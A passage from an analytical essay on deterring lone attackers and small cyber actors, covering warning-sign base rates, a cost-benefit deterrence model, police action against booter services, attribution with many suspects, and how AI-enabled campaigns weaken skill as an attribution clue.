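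The trend toward attackers without an ideology may be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than these documents suggest. The Commission gives no figure for the share of such attackers, and it still regards jihadist terrorism as the most common and most lethal kind. Most of the minors it mentions had links to jihadism. Anderson offers some support for the trend, describing people with a defined ideology as a shrinking part of Channel's caseload. But referrals depend on what worries teachers and police officers, and the Southport attack changed their concerns.

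Mixed motives are not new. Of the FBI's 52 attackers, the last of whom struck in 2015, three quarters supported more than one violent ideology or one that combined several themes. FBI analysts put ten of them, or 19%, in a category called "other" or idiosyncratic, and the RUSI consortium also classed 19% of its European cases as "other". Analysts have thus long been unable to place about a fifth of attackers clearly in a movement.

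The labels also cover different kinds of people. A man who hates society and wants it to collapse has a political aim of a sort, and he may choose his target to suit it. A teenager absorbed in footage of atrocities may have no aim beyond committing one. Someone who borrows slogans from several hostile movements may be a believer who understands the ideology poorly, or he may have decided on violence first and then looked for a justification. Threat modeling requires specifying what attackers want, which is hard when an attacker may not know himself or may give a different answer next month.

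Existing datasets are little help in estimating how common such people are, because their entry rules tend to exclude them. The FBI included only attackers with a social, political or ideological goal, and research on mass murder often uses a threshold of four deaths. The Southport attacker killed three people and had no known ideology, so both rules would exclude him.

Clemmow, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Disaggregating Lone-actor Grievance-fuelled Violence*, examined whether the distinction between lone-actor terrorists and mass murderers is meaningful. They pooled data on 68 American lone-actor terrorists and 115 people who had killed at least four victims alone. A computer grouped the 183 by their characteristics, without using the label "terrorist" or "mass murderer". Sorting them by background produced three groups. Everyone in the group the researchers called criminal had a previous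 conviction. In the unstable group, 92% had lived under chronic stress and 67% had a mental illness. The stable group had few of the usual risk factors, although 29% of its members had served in the military. About half of the terrorists were in the stable group, compared with 19% of the mass murderers. The unstable group included 19% of the terrorists and 44% of the mass murderers. Every group contained substantial numbers of both kinds of offender.

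The grouping was loose, scoring 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means compact and well-separated groups. The three groups are therefore better seen as tendencies than as types of person. *From violent lone-actor types to lone-actor grievance-fueled violence*, an article on a shooting at Aarhus University in Denmark, similarly argues against sorting attackers into categories such as terrorists, school shooters and workplace attackers, since research finds similar social and psychological processes in all of them. If that is correct, a service that looks for political extremism will miss people in much the same condition as those it finds.

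### Copying earlier attackers

An attacker who belongs to no movement may still have a role model. Threat assessors use "identification" to mean a desire to be like earlier attackers or to see oneself as a warrior or the agent of a cause. It goes beyond admiration because the person wants to be someone whose actions they once only praised. Rose and Morrison cite a study by Meloy and Gill in which at least 77% of 111 lone actors showed signs of identification. The definition also includes a fascination with weapons and military equipment, so the share who were imitating a particular attacker must be smaller.

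In the Southport case the warning signs were specific. The boy had searched for material on school shootings and called the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing a "good battle". Terrorist organisations have tried to exploit this interest in violence. Ellis and Pantucci note that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen published a magazine suggesting attacks, and that several plotters, some working alone, adopted its suggestions.

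An attacker can copy the method of an earlier one, years later and in a different country, without any contact between them that intelligence services could intercept. The only evidence left is what he has read, which is a poor guide to intentions. *The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) compared lone-actor terrorists with ordinary members of the public and found that the terrorists scored higher on nearly every measure of contact with extremism. The two exceptions were having read material by earlier lone attackers, such as manifestos, which about 12% of the public had done, and having read material about them, which about 19% had done.

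### Mental illness

Lone actors are much more likely to have a mental illness than terrorists who belong to groups. Rose and Morrison report that Corner and Gill matched the two kinds of offender in 2015 and found that the odds of mental illness were 13.49 times higher for lone actors. The ratio of percentages is smaller than the ratio of odds. If 3% of group members had an illness, these odds would imply that about 29% of lone actors did, or roughly ten times as many.

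Groups may turn away recruits who seem unreliable, which would leave such people to act alone if they act at all. The FBI's cases are compatible with this, since a group or organisation had rejected or marginalised 40% of the attackers at some point. Ellis and Pantucci suggest another possible explanation, that journalists ask about mental health more often when a man attacked alone than when he was part of a cell. The datasets rely heavily on press reports, so some of the gap may reflect what reporters asked.

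The rate of mental illness among lone attackers is less striking when compared with that of the general public. A quarter of the FBI's 52 attackers had a psychiatric diagnosis, and people close to the attacker suspected an undiagnosed disorder in 35% of cases. But about a quarter of the general population has a mental disorder at some point in their lives, and 26% of the ordinary people Clemmow and colleagues surveyed reported having had one. Clemmow and colleagues did find a higher rate among their terrorists, and the FBI, which had no medical records, probably missed some diagnoses. Even so, mental illness is far too common to identify likely attackers. Neither the European researchers nor Rose and Morrison found a link between mental health and leakage.

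### The same signs in harmless people

All of these collections start with people who attacked or tried to, then look back over their lives. In hindsight, a quarrel at work or a remark at dinner looks like a warning sign, but the collections don't include people who did the same things and never attacked. To learn whether a sign helps predict an attack, researchers need its base rate, which is how common it is in the whole population.

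Clemmow and colleagues' survey was the first serious attempt to measure how common the characteristics of lone-actor terrorists are in the general population. They turned the codebook that researchers had used to describe 125 lone-actor terrorists into a questionnaire and gave it to 2,108 adults under 51 in Britain, the United States and Western Europe. They put the most sensitive questions directly to about 700 of them. Of these, 12.8% had expressed a desire to hurt others, which would be more than six million people in a country of fifty million adults. About 7% had searched online for extremist material, 11% had interacted with extremists online and 3% had access to a stockpile of weapons.

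About 23% of respondents also knew someone with an extremist ideology, and 8% had witnessed a direct threat of extremist violence. Many people hear someone they know threaten violence, and nearly all of those threats are never carried out. Relatives who stay silent because they think a threat is just talk are therefore usually right about the threat.

The signs were more common among terrorists, who averaged 2.7 indicators on the sensitive questions about contact with extremism, compared with 0.7 for the public. No single factor separated the two groups, but a combination might be more informative.

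The survey's respondents belonged to a paid online panel and did not represent the population. An indirect method meant to get more honest answers failed, estimating that minus 40% of people had interacted with extremists online. The respondents also described themselves, while the information on the terrorists came from court papers and the press. Recent troubles such as debts, broken promises and deaths in the family appeared more often among the public than among the terrorists, probably because journalists seldom record things like a broken promise.

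Gill, Corner and colleagues (2022) avoided part of this problem by using British data that are not public. *What Do Closed Source Data Tell Us About Lone Actor Terrorist Behavior?* reports that the vast majority of lone-actor terrorists in Britain had shown a grievance, a growing intention to act, growing capability and signs of planning before their attack or arrest. This makes it less likely that the press invented the warning signs, but the study does not show how many other people display them.

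A more demanding test compares attackers with people who had already worried somebody. One widely used instrument, the TRAP-18, lists 18 indicators, including leakage and identification. *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism*, an article on its reliability, describes a study by Challacombe and Lucas of 58 members of an American anti-government movement, of whom 30 had committed violent or dangerous acts and 28 only non-violent crimes. TRAP-18 scores sorted 44 of the 58 correctly (76%), whereas calling everyone violent would have been right for 30 (52%). The authorities had already found all 58, and sorting known offenders is much easier than finding an unknown one among millions.

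The controlled studies have conflicting results on leakage. It was associated with violence among the 58. But when Meloy and colleagues compared school shooters with other students who had caused concern, five warning behaviours were significantly more common among the shooters, and leakage was not. Students who never attacked anyone had apparently also made threats and dropped hints.

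## Can people with unusual motives be deterred?

If warning signs cannot reliably pick out future attackers, a defender has to influence people whom nobody has identified. Deterrence can do this in principle, because a threat or a locked door affects everyone who knows about it, including people the police have never heard of. How well it works depends on what each person wants. The two inequalities from the first section combine into one, in which a person attacks when

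*p × G − q × C > S*

Here *p* is his chance of success, *G* is how much he values success, *q* is the chance of punishment, *C* is how bad the punishment would be for him, and *S* is how much he values his current life.

### Which terms can a threat still change?

Some small actors, including most ransomware affiliates, weigh costs much as a business does. A change in any of the five terms can sway them.

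Others give little weight to distant punishments. Suppose a teenager is considering paying a website to knock a rival offline. He values this at 10 and is 90% sure it will work, so with *S* at zero his expected gain is 9. He also thinks he has a 4% chance of a punishment he would count as a loss of 1,000. At full weight his expected loss is 40, and he would leave the rival alone. But the punishment is months away and he gives it a tenth of its weight, so it counts as 4 and he buys the attack. If the law doubles the penalty, the loss rises to 8 and he still buys. If two thirds of the websites that used to work for him stop working, his expected gain falls to 3 and he gives up.

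This also helps to explain the well-known finding that the certainty of capture deters ordinary crime a good deal more than the severity of the sentence, which the criminologist Daniel Nagin reported in his 2013 review of research on deterrence. In the inequality, doubling *q* has the same effect as doubling *C*, but doubling a sentence may not double *C*. One likely reason is that the extra years of a longer sentence come last, so offenders give them less weight. Suppose an offender gives each year in prison 20% less weight than the year before. Five years then count as 3.4 and ten years as 4.5, so doubling the sentence adds only a third to his expected loss, while doubling the chance of capture doubles it. For someone who halves the weight of each successive year, going from five years to ten adds just 3%.

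*C* is zero for someone who means to die, and it may be negative for someone who wants fame, since a trial brings more attention. Threatening harsher punishment won't deter the first and may encourage the second, so deterrence has to work through *p*, *G* or *S*. Suppose *C* is zero, success is worth 100 to an attacker and his present life is worth 5. He attacks unless his chance of success is below 5%, and few defences are that good. If his present life is worth 30, a defence that cuts his chance to 25% is enough. A job, a friend or treatment for depression might therefore make an ordinary defence effective by raising *S*. Low values of *S* are probably common among lone actors, since many of those the FBI studied had been suicidal at some point.

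| Term | People who weigh costs | People who ignore distant costs | People who want to die or be famous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, *p* | Can change the decision | Can, if they meet the obstacle at once | Can, but it may have to fall very low |
| Worth of success, *G* | Hard to change | Friends' disapproval may lower it | Depends partly on how others react |
| Chance of punishment, *q* | Can change the decision | Can, if punishment follows quickly | Matters only if capture comes before the attack |
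| Size of punishment, *C* | Can change the decision | Hardly matters | Irrelevant, or an attraction |
| Present life, *S* | Can change the decision | Can change the decision | Can, but slowly |

### Terrorist groups have parts that a threat can reach

Research on deterring terrorists began as a reaction to the attacks of September 2001 (Sin 2024, *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition*), so much of it is about al-Qaeda and similar organisations. Davis and Jenkins wrote one of the earliest studies, *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism* (2002), at RAND for the Pentagon's research agency. They called deterrence "too limiting and too naive" as a guiding idea and preferred the broader notion of influence, which ranges from co-opting people to crushing them as an example to others.

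Much of what Davis and Jenkins recommended is still deterrence. They divided al-Qaeda into leaders, lieutenants, financiers, recruiters, foot soldiers and sympathetic preachers. Osama bin Laden might have felt he had nothing to lose, but some of his donors had wealth, families and prestige. A recruit who accepts death in a spectacular attack may still not want to die in a failed one, and Davis and Jenkins argued from the historical record that even hardened terrorists dislike operational risk.

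Trager and Zagorcheva took this further in 2006. They pointed out that a plot is usually least likely to succeed at the beginning, so a smaller threat is enough to stop it then. Suppose a plotter values success at 100. When he starts out he thinks he has a 5% chance, so the plot is worth 5 to him. A 10% risk of a punishment that he counts as 60 counts as 6 against it, which is enough to put him off. The night before the attack he thinks he has a 60% chance, so the plot is worth 60 and the same risk won't stop him. They also argued that a state can threaten a group's political goals when its members don't care about their own lives. In the southern Philippines, the government and the United States accommodated some of the aims of the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, and made it clear that this would end if the group worked with al-Qaeda.

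In his 2011 article *Deterring the Undeterrable*, the political scientist Alex Wilner added delegitimisation to punishment and denial as a method of deterrence. It means attacking the religious or political arguments that justify the violence, so that the attacker, or people whose respect he wants, see less merit in the violence. Davis and Jenkins had a similar idea. They thought a would-be martyr's decision probably rested on four beliefs: that the act is righteous and that heaven will reward it (both part of *G*), that the future is otherwise unbearable (a low *S*), and that his family will benefit or at least not suffer too much (which keeps *C* small).

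Most of this does not apply to lone actors, who have no donors to frighten, no territory to lose and no local war whose outcome a government could change. Trager and Zagorcheva acknowledge in a footnote that they focus on classes of people who are essential to a group. Their method relies on some members being less committed than others, but a lone actor leads, funds and carries out the attack himself. Delegitimisation requires a doctrine and some authority he respects, and a person who hates everyone may have neither.

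I can't be certain how many lone actors this leaves out of reach, and neither can anyone else.

 

Lone actors are in one respect easier to deter than organisations, because nobody replaces a lone actor who gives up, whereas a group that loses a frightened recruit can find another. A lone actor also has to do all the buying and preparing himself, and may meet obstacles in doing so. Even someone who doesn't fear prison has a reason to avoid being caught early, because it would prevent the attack. That risk matters most in complicated projects, where a beginner spends months preparing with little prospect of success. It matters less for a knife attack, which needs almost no preparation, and a tool that made beginners confident of success would shorten the preparation for more ambitious plots.

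Delay may also help. Davis and Jenkins observe that people behave inconsistently from day to day, so a zealot who says "No" may only mean "Not today". The same inconsistency can also turn a harmless person into a dangerous one.

### Police action against websites that sell attacks

The best evidence on deterring unskilled small actors comes from a much less serious crime, denial-of-service attacks, which flood a computer or website with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks for about $10 to $20 a month, and customers need no technical skill. Many customers are young, many wrongly believe the service is legal, and they often target other players of online games. They take few precautions. Fewer than 3% of the visits to booters that police had seized came through public proxies, which hide a visitor's address.

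Researchers can count these attacks. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre collects data from decoy machines that resemble the badly configured servers booters use to amplify their traffic. When a booter tries to use a decoy, the decoy records the intended victim. Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters* (2019), combined five years of these records with the running totals that booters publish to attract customers. They modelled the weekly number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for growth, the seasons and Easter, and looked for periods when attacks fell well below the model's predictions. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, in *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), used similar methods and four datasets to study the larger police operations of 2022 and 2023.

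The last column of the table multiplies the size of each fall by its length.

| Event | Fall in attacks | Length | Weeks' worth of attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Sentencing in the case of the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Police close Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
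| Sentencing of a man behind the Mirai attacks, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
| Police seize 49 web addresses, December 2022 | 20–40% | About 6 weeks | 1.2–2.4 |
| Police seize 13 web addresses, May 2023 | No clear effect | None | About 0 |

Even the most effective of these events prevented only about a month's worth of attacks. The HackForums closure followed a phone call between the forum's owner and an FBI agent. Customers went to the forum to find and compare booters, which made it a chokepoint, meaning a service that many attackers need and few suppliers provide. Closing Webstresser removed only one seller, and the market recovered within weeks.

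The severity of the sentence does not seem to explain the differences. The Mirai sentence was six months of home confinement, community service and a large payment to the victim, and it coincided with the deepest fall. A two-year sentence given in April 2017 to the operator of another booter coincided with no significant fall. Collier and colleagues conclude that sentencing has no consistent effect.

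Collier and colleagues found the falls in attacks first and then looked for causes among about a dozen police actions and court cases, so a few matches could be coincidences. Some effects also overlap, since police in 13 countries arrested 34 booter users and cautioned 101 suspects in December 2016, during the fall that followed the HackForums closure. Differences between countries make a causal link more plausible. The December 2018 operation cut attacks on American targets by 49% but had no significant effect in France, which may have a separate French-language market. When Dutch police led the action against Webstresser, attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146% for four weeks, presumably in revenge.

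In the much larger 2022 operation, police took down 48 booters, about half of those then operating, and 25 of them returned, typically within a day. Their replacement sites received 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones, yet the total number of attacks recovered in about six weeks. Customers had probably moved to new booters or found other means of attack. All 11 booters that police seized in May 2023 came back, nine of them for the second time. The 2022 operation seems to have driven out the less committed sellers, so the 2023 seizures targeted people who were harder to discourage.

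Even the fall of 20–40% is probably an upper limit, because attacks often dip around Christmas. In two of the four datasets, attacks also fell significantly at Christmas 2021, when there was no such operation. Vu and colleagues write that the recovery took about as long as in 2018, although the 2018 effect lasted ten weeks in the earlier study.

### Warnings and traps

Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) tried a cheaper method. From late December 2017 to June 2018, it spent a few thousand pounds on Google advertisements that warned people in Britain searching for booters that the attacks were illegal. Collier and colleagues compared attacks on British and American targets, using an index set at 100 for both countries in June 2016. During 2017, the index had been growing at a rate of 3.2 for Britain and 5.3 for the United States. During the campaign, American growth rose to 6.8, while British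 growth stopped, at −0.1. British growth resumed a few months after the advertisements ended.

The comparison assumes that many people attack targets in their own country, and there is some evidence for this. In data from one booter, 48% of attacks on the Netherlands came from within the country. Collier and colleagues think the advertisements mainly kept newcomers out and had less effect on existing customers.

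Later campaigns did not clearly reproduce the British result. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) evaluated seven campaigns in six European countries, using similar countries without campaigns for comparison. Five had no significant effect. Attacks fell by 36% during the Portuguese campaign and rose by 30% during one of the Dutch campaigns. Moneva and Leukfeldt suggest that the British result may have been partly due to police visits to the homes of potential offenders in the same period, or may not have been robust. If the visits made the difference, that would fit Nagin's conclusion, since a home visit is good evidence to potential offenders that the police can find them.

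Before the 2022 operation, the NCA also set up fake booters, which warned people who registered that they had been dealing with the police. *Taking Down Booters*, a post on the Cambridge researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, says the purpose was to undermine trust in the market. A customer who suspects that the next site is a trap has to both lower *p* and raise *q*. The fake sites drew about 7,000 visits in two months, but interest faded after about a week. HackForums users became more likely to mention the risk of arrest than they had been five years earlier, and fewer claimed that booters were legal. Attacks recovered anyway, perhaps because the people who had become more cautious were no longer the main customers.

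Collier and colleagues doubt that any of this is deterrence in the classical sense of changing how people calculate risk. They think the warnings worked by undermining a shared belief that booting is harmless and more or less legal. The two explanations are hard to separate, because someone who learns that an act is a crime may come to see it as both riskier and worse.

Small obstacles deter booter customers because they have little to gain, so it would be unwise to expect the same response from people planning murder. After PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid that way switched to Bitcoin. Online drug markets have been harder to deter, and one study found that publicised sentences seemed to increase their revenue.

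### Protected targets and withheld publicity

Denial does not depend on an attacker's fear of punishment, but he can respond to it by switching to another target or kind of attack. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero found in 2005 that airport metal detectors reduced hijackings. An earlier study by Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that other kinds of hostage-taking increased after airports introduced the detectors. The Southport attacker's switch from one pupil to another at his old school was a small example of this displacement.

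Displacement rarely cancels the whole benefit of protection. If an attacker's second choice would kill half as many people, protecting the first choice saves half the lives even if he always switches. Protection helps least when an attacker has many equally good targets, as someone who wants to stab strangers does, and more when an attack requires a scarce material or skill.

Deterrence also depends on how a defence fails. Davis and Jenkins distinguish between a defence that leaves some entrances unguarded and one that fails at random. Suppose one system guards half of all entrances perfectly, and another stops half of all attempts at every entrance. Both stop half of the attackers who choose an entrance blindly. An attacker who knows which entrances are unguarded will always get past the first system but has a 50% chance against the second, so only the second deters him.

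Other people can also lower *G* for someone who wants fame. Nearly all the attackers in the FBI's study had produced something for others to see. In 2018, the criminologists Adam Lankford and Eric Madfis proposed that news organisations stop publishing the names and photographs of mass killers but still report everything else. After the Christchurch mosque shootings of 2019, New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, refused to say the attacker's name.

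There is little direct evidence on whether restraint in news coverage prevents attacks. The closest evidence is that suicides on the Vienna underground fell sharply after Austrian newspapers toned down their coverage of them in 1987. That is encouraging about preventing imitation, but less so about deterring attackers who want fame, because they can now post videos themselves and may care more about the admiration of a small online group than about the front page. Restraint also has to be widespread and known in advance, since one newspaper leaving out an attacker's picture changes little if the others print it.

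Withholding all information about attacks and attackers would have drawbacks. Potential offenders can be discouraged by arrests and failed attacks only if they hear about them, and publishing a text can help identify its author, as it did with Kaczynski's manifesto.

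## Why is it harder to name the culprit when there are many suspects?

Punishing an attacker requires identifying him, which is harder when there are many suspects. Suppose someone has attacked a company, and investigators find a clue that is 20 times more likely to point to a given suspect if he is guilty than if he is innocent. There are five suspects, all equally likely at first. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, the suspect the clue points to gets a weight of 20 and the other four get a weight of 1 each, so the chance that he did it is 20 in 24, or 83%. With 100 equally likely suspects, the same clue gives a chance of 20 in 119, or 17%.

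Suppose the defender counts punishing the culprit as a gain of 1 and punishing an innocent person as a loss of 3. She should then punish only if she is at least 75% sure. She would punish her main suspect if she were 83% sure, but not if she were 17% sure, because she would lose heavily on average. In the second case she holds back even though he is still 20 times as likely to be the culprit as anyone else on the list. If he knows this, the threat of punishment won't deter him.

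More clues can rescue her, provided that they are independent of one another.

| Equal suspects | Confidence after one clue | Clues needed to reach 75% | Confidence then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1 | 83% |
| 100 | 17% | 2 | 80% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 4 | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002% | 5 | 76% |

Identifying the culprit among a million suspects would take only four more clues than among five if the clues were independent, but they seldom are. An attacker who borrows someone else's server may well borrow that person's language settings and favourite tools too, and then the three clues are worth about as much as one.

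### Why large attacks seldom stay anonymous

Tracing an attack also costs money. *Tipping the Scales* (2015), by the political scientist Jon Lindsay, models attackers and defenders who both take this into account. A victim who loses a few hundred dollars won't pay for a forensic investigation, but a government that has lost something vital will spend a great deal to find out who did it. An ambitious attacker also has more to hide, and a slip at any stage can expose him. Attackers who understand this keep their attacks small, so the model predicts many small anonymous attacks and few large ones, with deterrence failing mostly where an attack does little damage. The market in booters largely fits this pattern, with thousands of petty attacks and a handful of convictions.

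*Deterring Cyber Coercion* (Blagden, 2020) makes a similar argument about states. As attacks become more severe, the victim becomes more determined to punish them and fewer people are capable of them. If small actors could do large damage, the victim would still be more determined, but the pool of capable people would no longer shrink. Investigators would have a bigger budget but still face many suspects, as in the bottom rows of the table, and the extra money would help only if the attacker had left evidence. The closest thing to a test is the seven-year investigation of the anthrax letters, which ended with Bruce Ivins dying before prosecutors could charge him.

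Blagden offers another answer to anonymity, that a defender may not need a name. An attacker who wants to change another's behaviour has to reveal his aims, and the defender can threaten those. For example, a country that suspects a NATO member, but doesn't know which one, can retaliate against an interest that all the members share. Blagden admits that this may hurt innocent states and civilians. This approach hardly works against small actors. Some don't want to change anyone's behaviour, and those with a cause may share it with millions of peaceful people, whom a government can't decently punish for what one person did.

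### A game with many suspects

Lindsay's argument is about how hard the defender looks for the culprit. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) takes the defender's information as given and examines how several possible attackers affect one another.

Their game has *n* attackers and one defender. At most one attacker gets an opportunity, and only he knows how much he would gain by using it. The defender then sees either nothing unusual or a clue that points, more or less reliably, to someone, and decides whom to punish, if anyone. She can make three kinds of error:

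- A false alarm is a sign of an attack that never happened. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database, which turned out to be the work of hackers whom the Michigan Democratic Party had hired to simulate one.
- A detection failure is an attack that she misses. While the Stuxnet computer worm was damaging Iran's centrifuges, the Iranians suspected faulty parts, bad engineering or domestic sabotage.
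- A misidentification is an attack that she notices but blames on the wrong attacker.

An attacker goes ahead if his gain is larger than the *increase* in his expected punishment. Suppose he faces a 10% risk of punishment when nobody attacks, because of false alarms, and a 40% risk if he attacks. Attacking then raises his risk by only 30 percentage points. This is why reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence in the model.

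The attackers in this game have no direct dealings with one another, yet one attacker's aggression makes the others bolder. Suppose there are two attackers, A and B, and a clue that is three times likelier to appear if B is responsible. (These numbers are invented too.) If they attack equally often, the clue makes B 75% likely to be the culprit, and a defender who wants to be 70% sure will punish him. If A starts attacking three times as often, the same clue makes B only 50% likely, and the defender holds back. B then has less to fear and attacks more, but this also makes him more suspect. At about 2.3 times his old rate, the clue makes him 70% likely to be the culprit, and the defender will punish him again. Because suspicion depends on how often each attacks relative to the others, the game settles at a single outcome, whereas models of crime waves often allow several.

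So a government can't safely concentrate on its strongest opponents. Baliga and colleagues criticise the American cyber strategy of 2018 for focusing on Russia and China. If that focus encourages others to attack, Russia and China become less suspect after any given attack and can act more freely. Many small attackers could reduce suspicion of the strongest ones in the same way.

### How better attribution can backfire

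Some improvements in attribution always help, such as detecting more attacks when the defender can also tell who made the newly detected ones. But Baliga and colleagues found two kinds that can do harm, and worked through an example of each.

The first uses Iran as the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia as the possible attackers. At the start, Israel uses 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia 50%. Iran needs 75% confidence to retaliate. One clue makes Israel 76% likely to be responsible, a second clue can only mean Saudi Arabia, and a third of each country's attacks go unnoticed. Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they produce the clue that used to mean Saudi Arabia. The consequences follow one from another:

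1. The second clue now makes Saudi Arabia only 38% likely, so Iran stops retaliating after it.
2. With nothing to fear, Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity.
3. Some Saudi attacks produce the first clue, which now makes Israel only 62% likely. Iran stops retaliating after that one as well.
4. Israel also attacks at every opportunity.

Iran detects more attacks than before and deters none.

The second example has a single attacker, North Korea, and a clue that is sometimes a false alarm, such as an attack from North Korean servers. North Korea attacks a quarter of the time, and the United States retaliates after two thirds of the alarms. American analysts then discover a fragment of code that only North Korea uses, though they find it in only a quarter of its attacks. Finding the fragment makes them certain, but not finding it gives them a new reason to suspect a false alarm, so the United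 States retaliates after only a third of the alarms without it. North Korea then attacks a third of the time instead of a quarter.

In both examples, the trouble arises because the defender decides how to respond only after each attack. Baliga and colleagues find that she does better if she can commit in advance to a policy, typically one of punishing more often after strong clues and sometimes less often after weak ones. *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, an essay by the same three researchers in The National Interest, also recommends concentrating on the opponents who are easiest to deter, who may not be the most aggressive.

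The results depend on attackers who calculate and who know roughly how good the defender is at attribution. A defender who improves in secret can only gain. Many booter customers did not even know that they were breaking the law, so a subtle change in police forensics would not have made them bolder or more cautious. Other attackers cannot be deterred. In the model, someone who would gain more from attacking than he would lose from punishment, even if punishment were certain, attacks at every opportunity, whatever the others do. The examples predict nothing more about his behaviour, but he still affects everyone else's, because a calculating attacker is harder to identify among many reckless ones.

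The defender also has to know who the *n* attackers are and roughly how aggressive each one is. She can draw up such a list for governments, but usually not for private individuals.

### Three teenagers and an invented Romanian

In February 1998 intruders got into at least 11 unclassified American military computer systems. Investigators of the case, code-named Solar Sunrise, suspected Iraq because the United States was sending about 2,000 Marines to the region in a dispute over weapons inspections. The intruders' trail also ran through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the few gateways into Iraq (National Security Archive, 2023). According to Baliga and colleagues, the US government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. After three weeks investigators identified two teenagers in California and an older one in Israel, Ehud Tenenbaum, who was guiding them.

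The mistake came partly from an incomplete list of suspects. The clue described earlier gives 83% among five equally likely suspects. If investigators list five governments but leave out 95 equally likely hackers, they will report 83% when the right answer is 17%, and they can't detect the error from the arithmetic.

At least one person doubted that Iraq was behind the attack. BRG's *Nervous System*, an article from a consulting firm, describes a hacker at the National Security Agency who had planned a similar attack for a possible exercise. He thought the real one was meandering and almost pointless, and a poor effort if Iraq was behind it. The lack of skill was a good clue that it wasn't. The Register's *Solar Sunrise hacker 'Analyzer' escapes jail* reports that an Israeli court gave Tenenbaum six months of community service, a suspended prison sentence and a fine of about $18,000.

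Guccifer 2.0 was the reverse case, a state posing as an individual. In June 2016 a blogger of that name claimed to be a lone Romanian who had hacked the Democratic National Committee. Baliga and colleagues write that people at first attributed the hack to him, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts 12 Russian Intelligence Officers for Hacking Offenses* gives a slightly different order of events. Prosecutors allege that Russian military intelligence officers invented him only after others had publicly accused Russia, and that they used a server in Moscow to look up English phrases that appeared in his first post no more than a few hours later. None of the 12 accused officers has stood trial.

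Guccifer 2.0 was a cover story that did not hold up for long. Blaming a lone hacker works only if people believe a lone hacker could have done the job, so this kind of cover story becomes more convincing as individuals become more capable.

### Attackers whose names the police learn at once

Police, by contrast, usually identify violent lone actors within hours, because the attacker is dead or under arrest at the scene or has announced himself. In Christchurch they caught the gunman about twenty minutes after the first emergency call. Being found with the weapon is far stronger evidence than any number of the clues in the table, even though millions of people could have bought a similar one.

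The exceptions, such as Kaczynski and the sender of the anthrax letters, mostly attacked from a distance. Distance hides an attacker, and both hacking and deliberately spreading disease can be done remotely.

When someone attacks in person, the failure comes before the attack. In Southport the authorities had known the killer's name for years and failed to act on ample warnings. His record was extreme, and when the warnings are fainter, picking out a future attacker is harder than identifying the culprit after an attack, because the suspects include everybody who might one day carry one out. If one person in a million will do so, someone who shows a warning sign that is 20 times more common among future attackers than among other people still has only about a one in 50,000 chance of becoming an attacker.

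### Does AI remove skill as a clue?

Few attackers used to have the skill to carry out difficult intrusions, so investigators started with a short list of suspects. If only five teams in the world could have carried out an intrusion, one decent clue might be enough to identify the culprit. If AI systems let another 95 teams do it, the same clue leaves investigators only 17% confident that they have the right team.

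Anthropic's September threat report (2026) describes individuals who ran campaigns against many victims, work that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. It concludes that sophistication has "stopped being a reliable signal" of who is responsible. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), also from Anthropic, questions whether sophistication is a good measure of how dangerous an attacker is. Google seems to have seen something similar, judging by *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026).

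Yet investigators keep attributing attacks. In *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state, with "high confidence" according to Fortune (2025). *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* (Riley, 2026) describes cases from the 2026 report, including a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations. Anthropic placed it in Changsha and identified two of its members as undergraduates. Another group's activity matched public reporting on a Russian espionage group, and its most common targets were Ukrainian officials, soldiers and diplomats. The choice of target still helps investigators identify a state, but it helps much less when the attacker wants money or has personal motives.

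*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that AI attack tools give up stealth for speed and leave noisy evidence behind. Google attributed what it called the first fully automated cyberattack to Russian-speaking hackers, but that description doesn't identify them. Criminals also change names, as ransomware affiliates do, so even a firm link between two attacks may not lead to a person.

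Anthropic could examine the attackers' activity because they were using its own service, an advantage that victims lack. But it reports only the cases it caught, so its reports don't show how many others went unnoticed. A developer can't examine activity this way when an attacker uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download, alter and run without its maker being able to see. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) adds that the makers of Chinese models don't report criminal use of their products.

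One of his examples is an intrusion in Taiwan in July 2026. Up to eight AI agents worked for four days, broke into at least 85 government accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli security firm Dream analysed the attack but could not determine which model the attackers had used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion but did not name a culprit. Governments sometimes have diplomatic reasons for not naming one, so the omission is weak evidence that AI hid the culprit.

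## What has happened when police went after ransomware affiliates?

Police have found it easier to name people in the ransomware business, because its members have to deal with one another and leave records when they do. Affiliates are also the small actors whom a deterrent threat should reach most easily. Police have spent several years arresting them, seizing the servers they rent and publishing their names, and there is a fair amount of evidence about what happened next.

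### How ransomware as a service works

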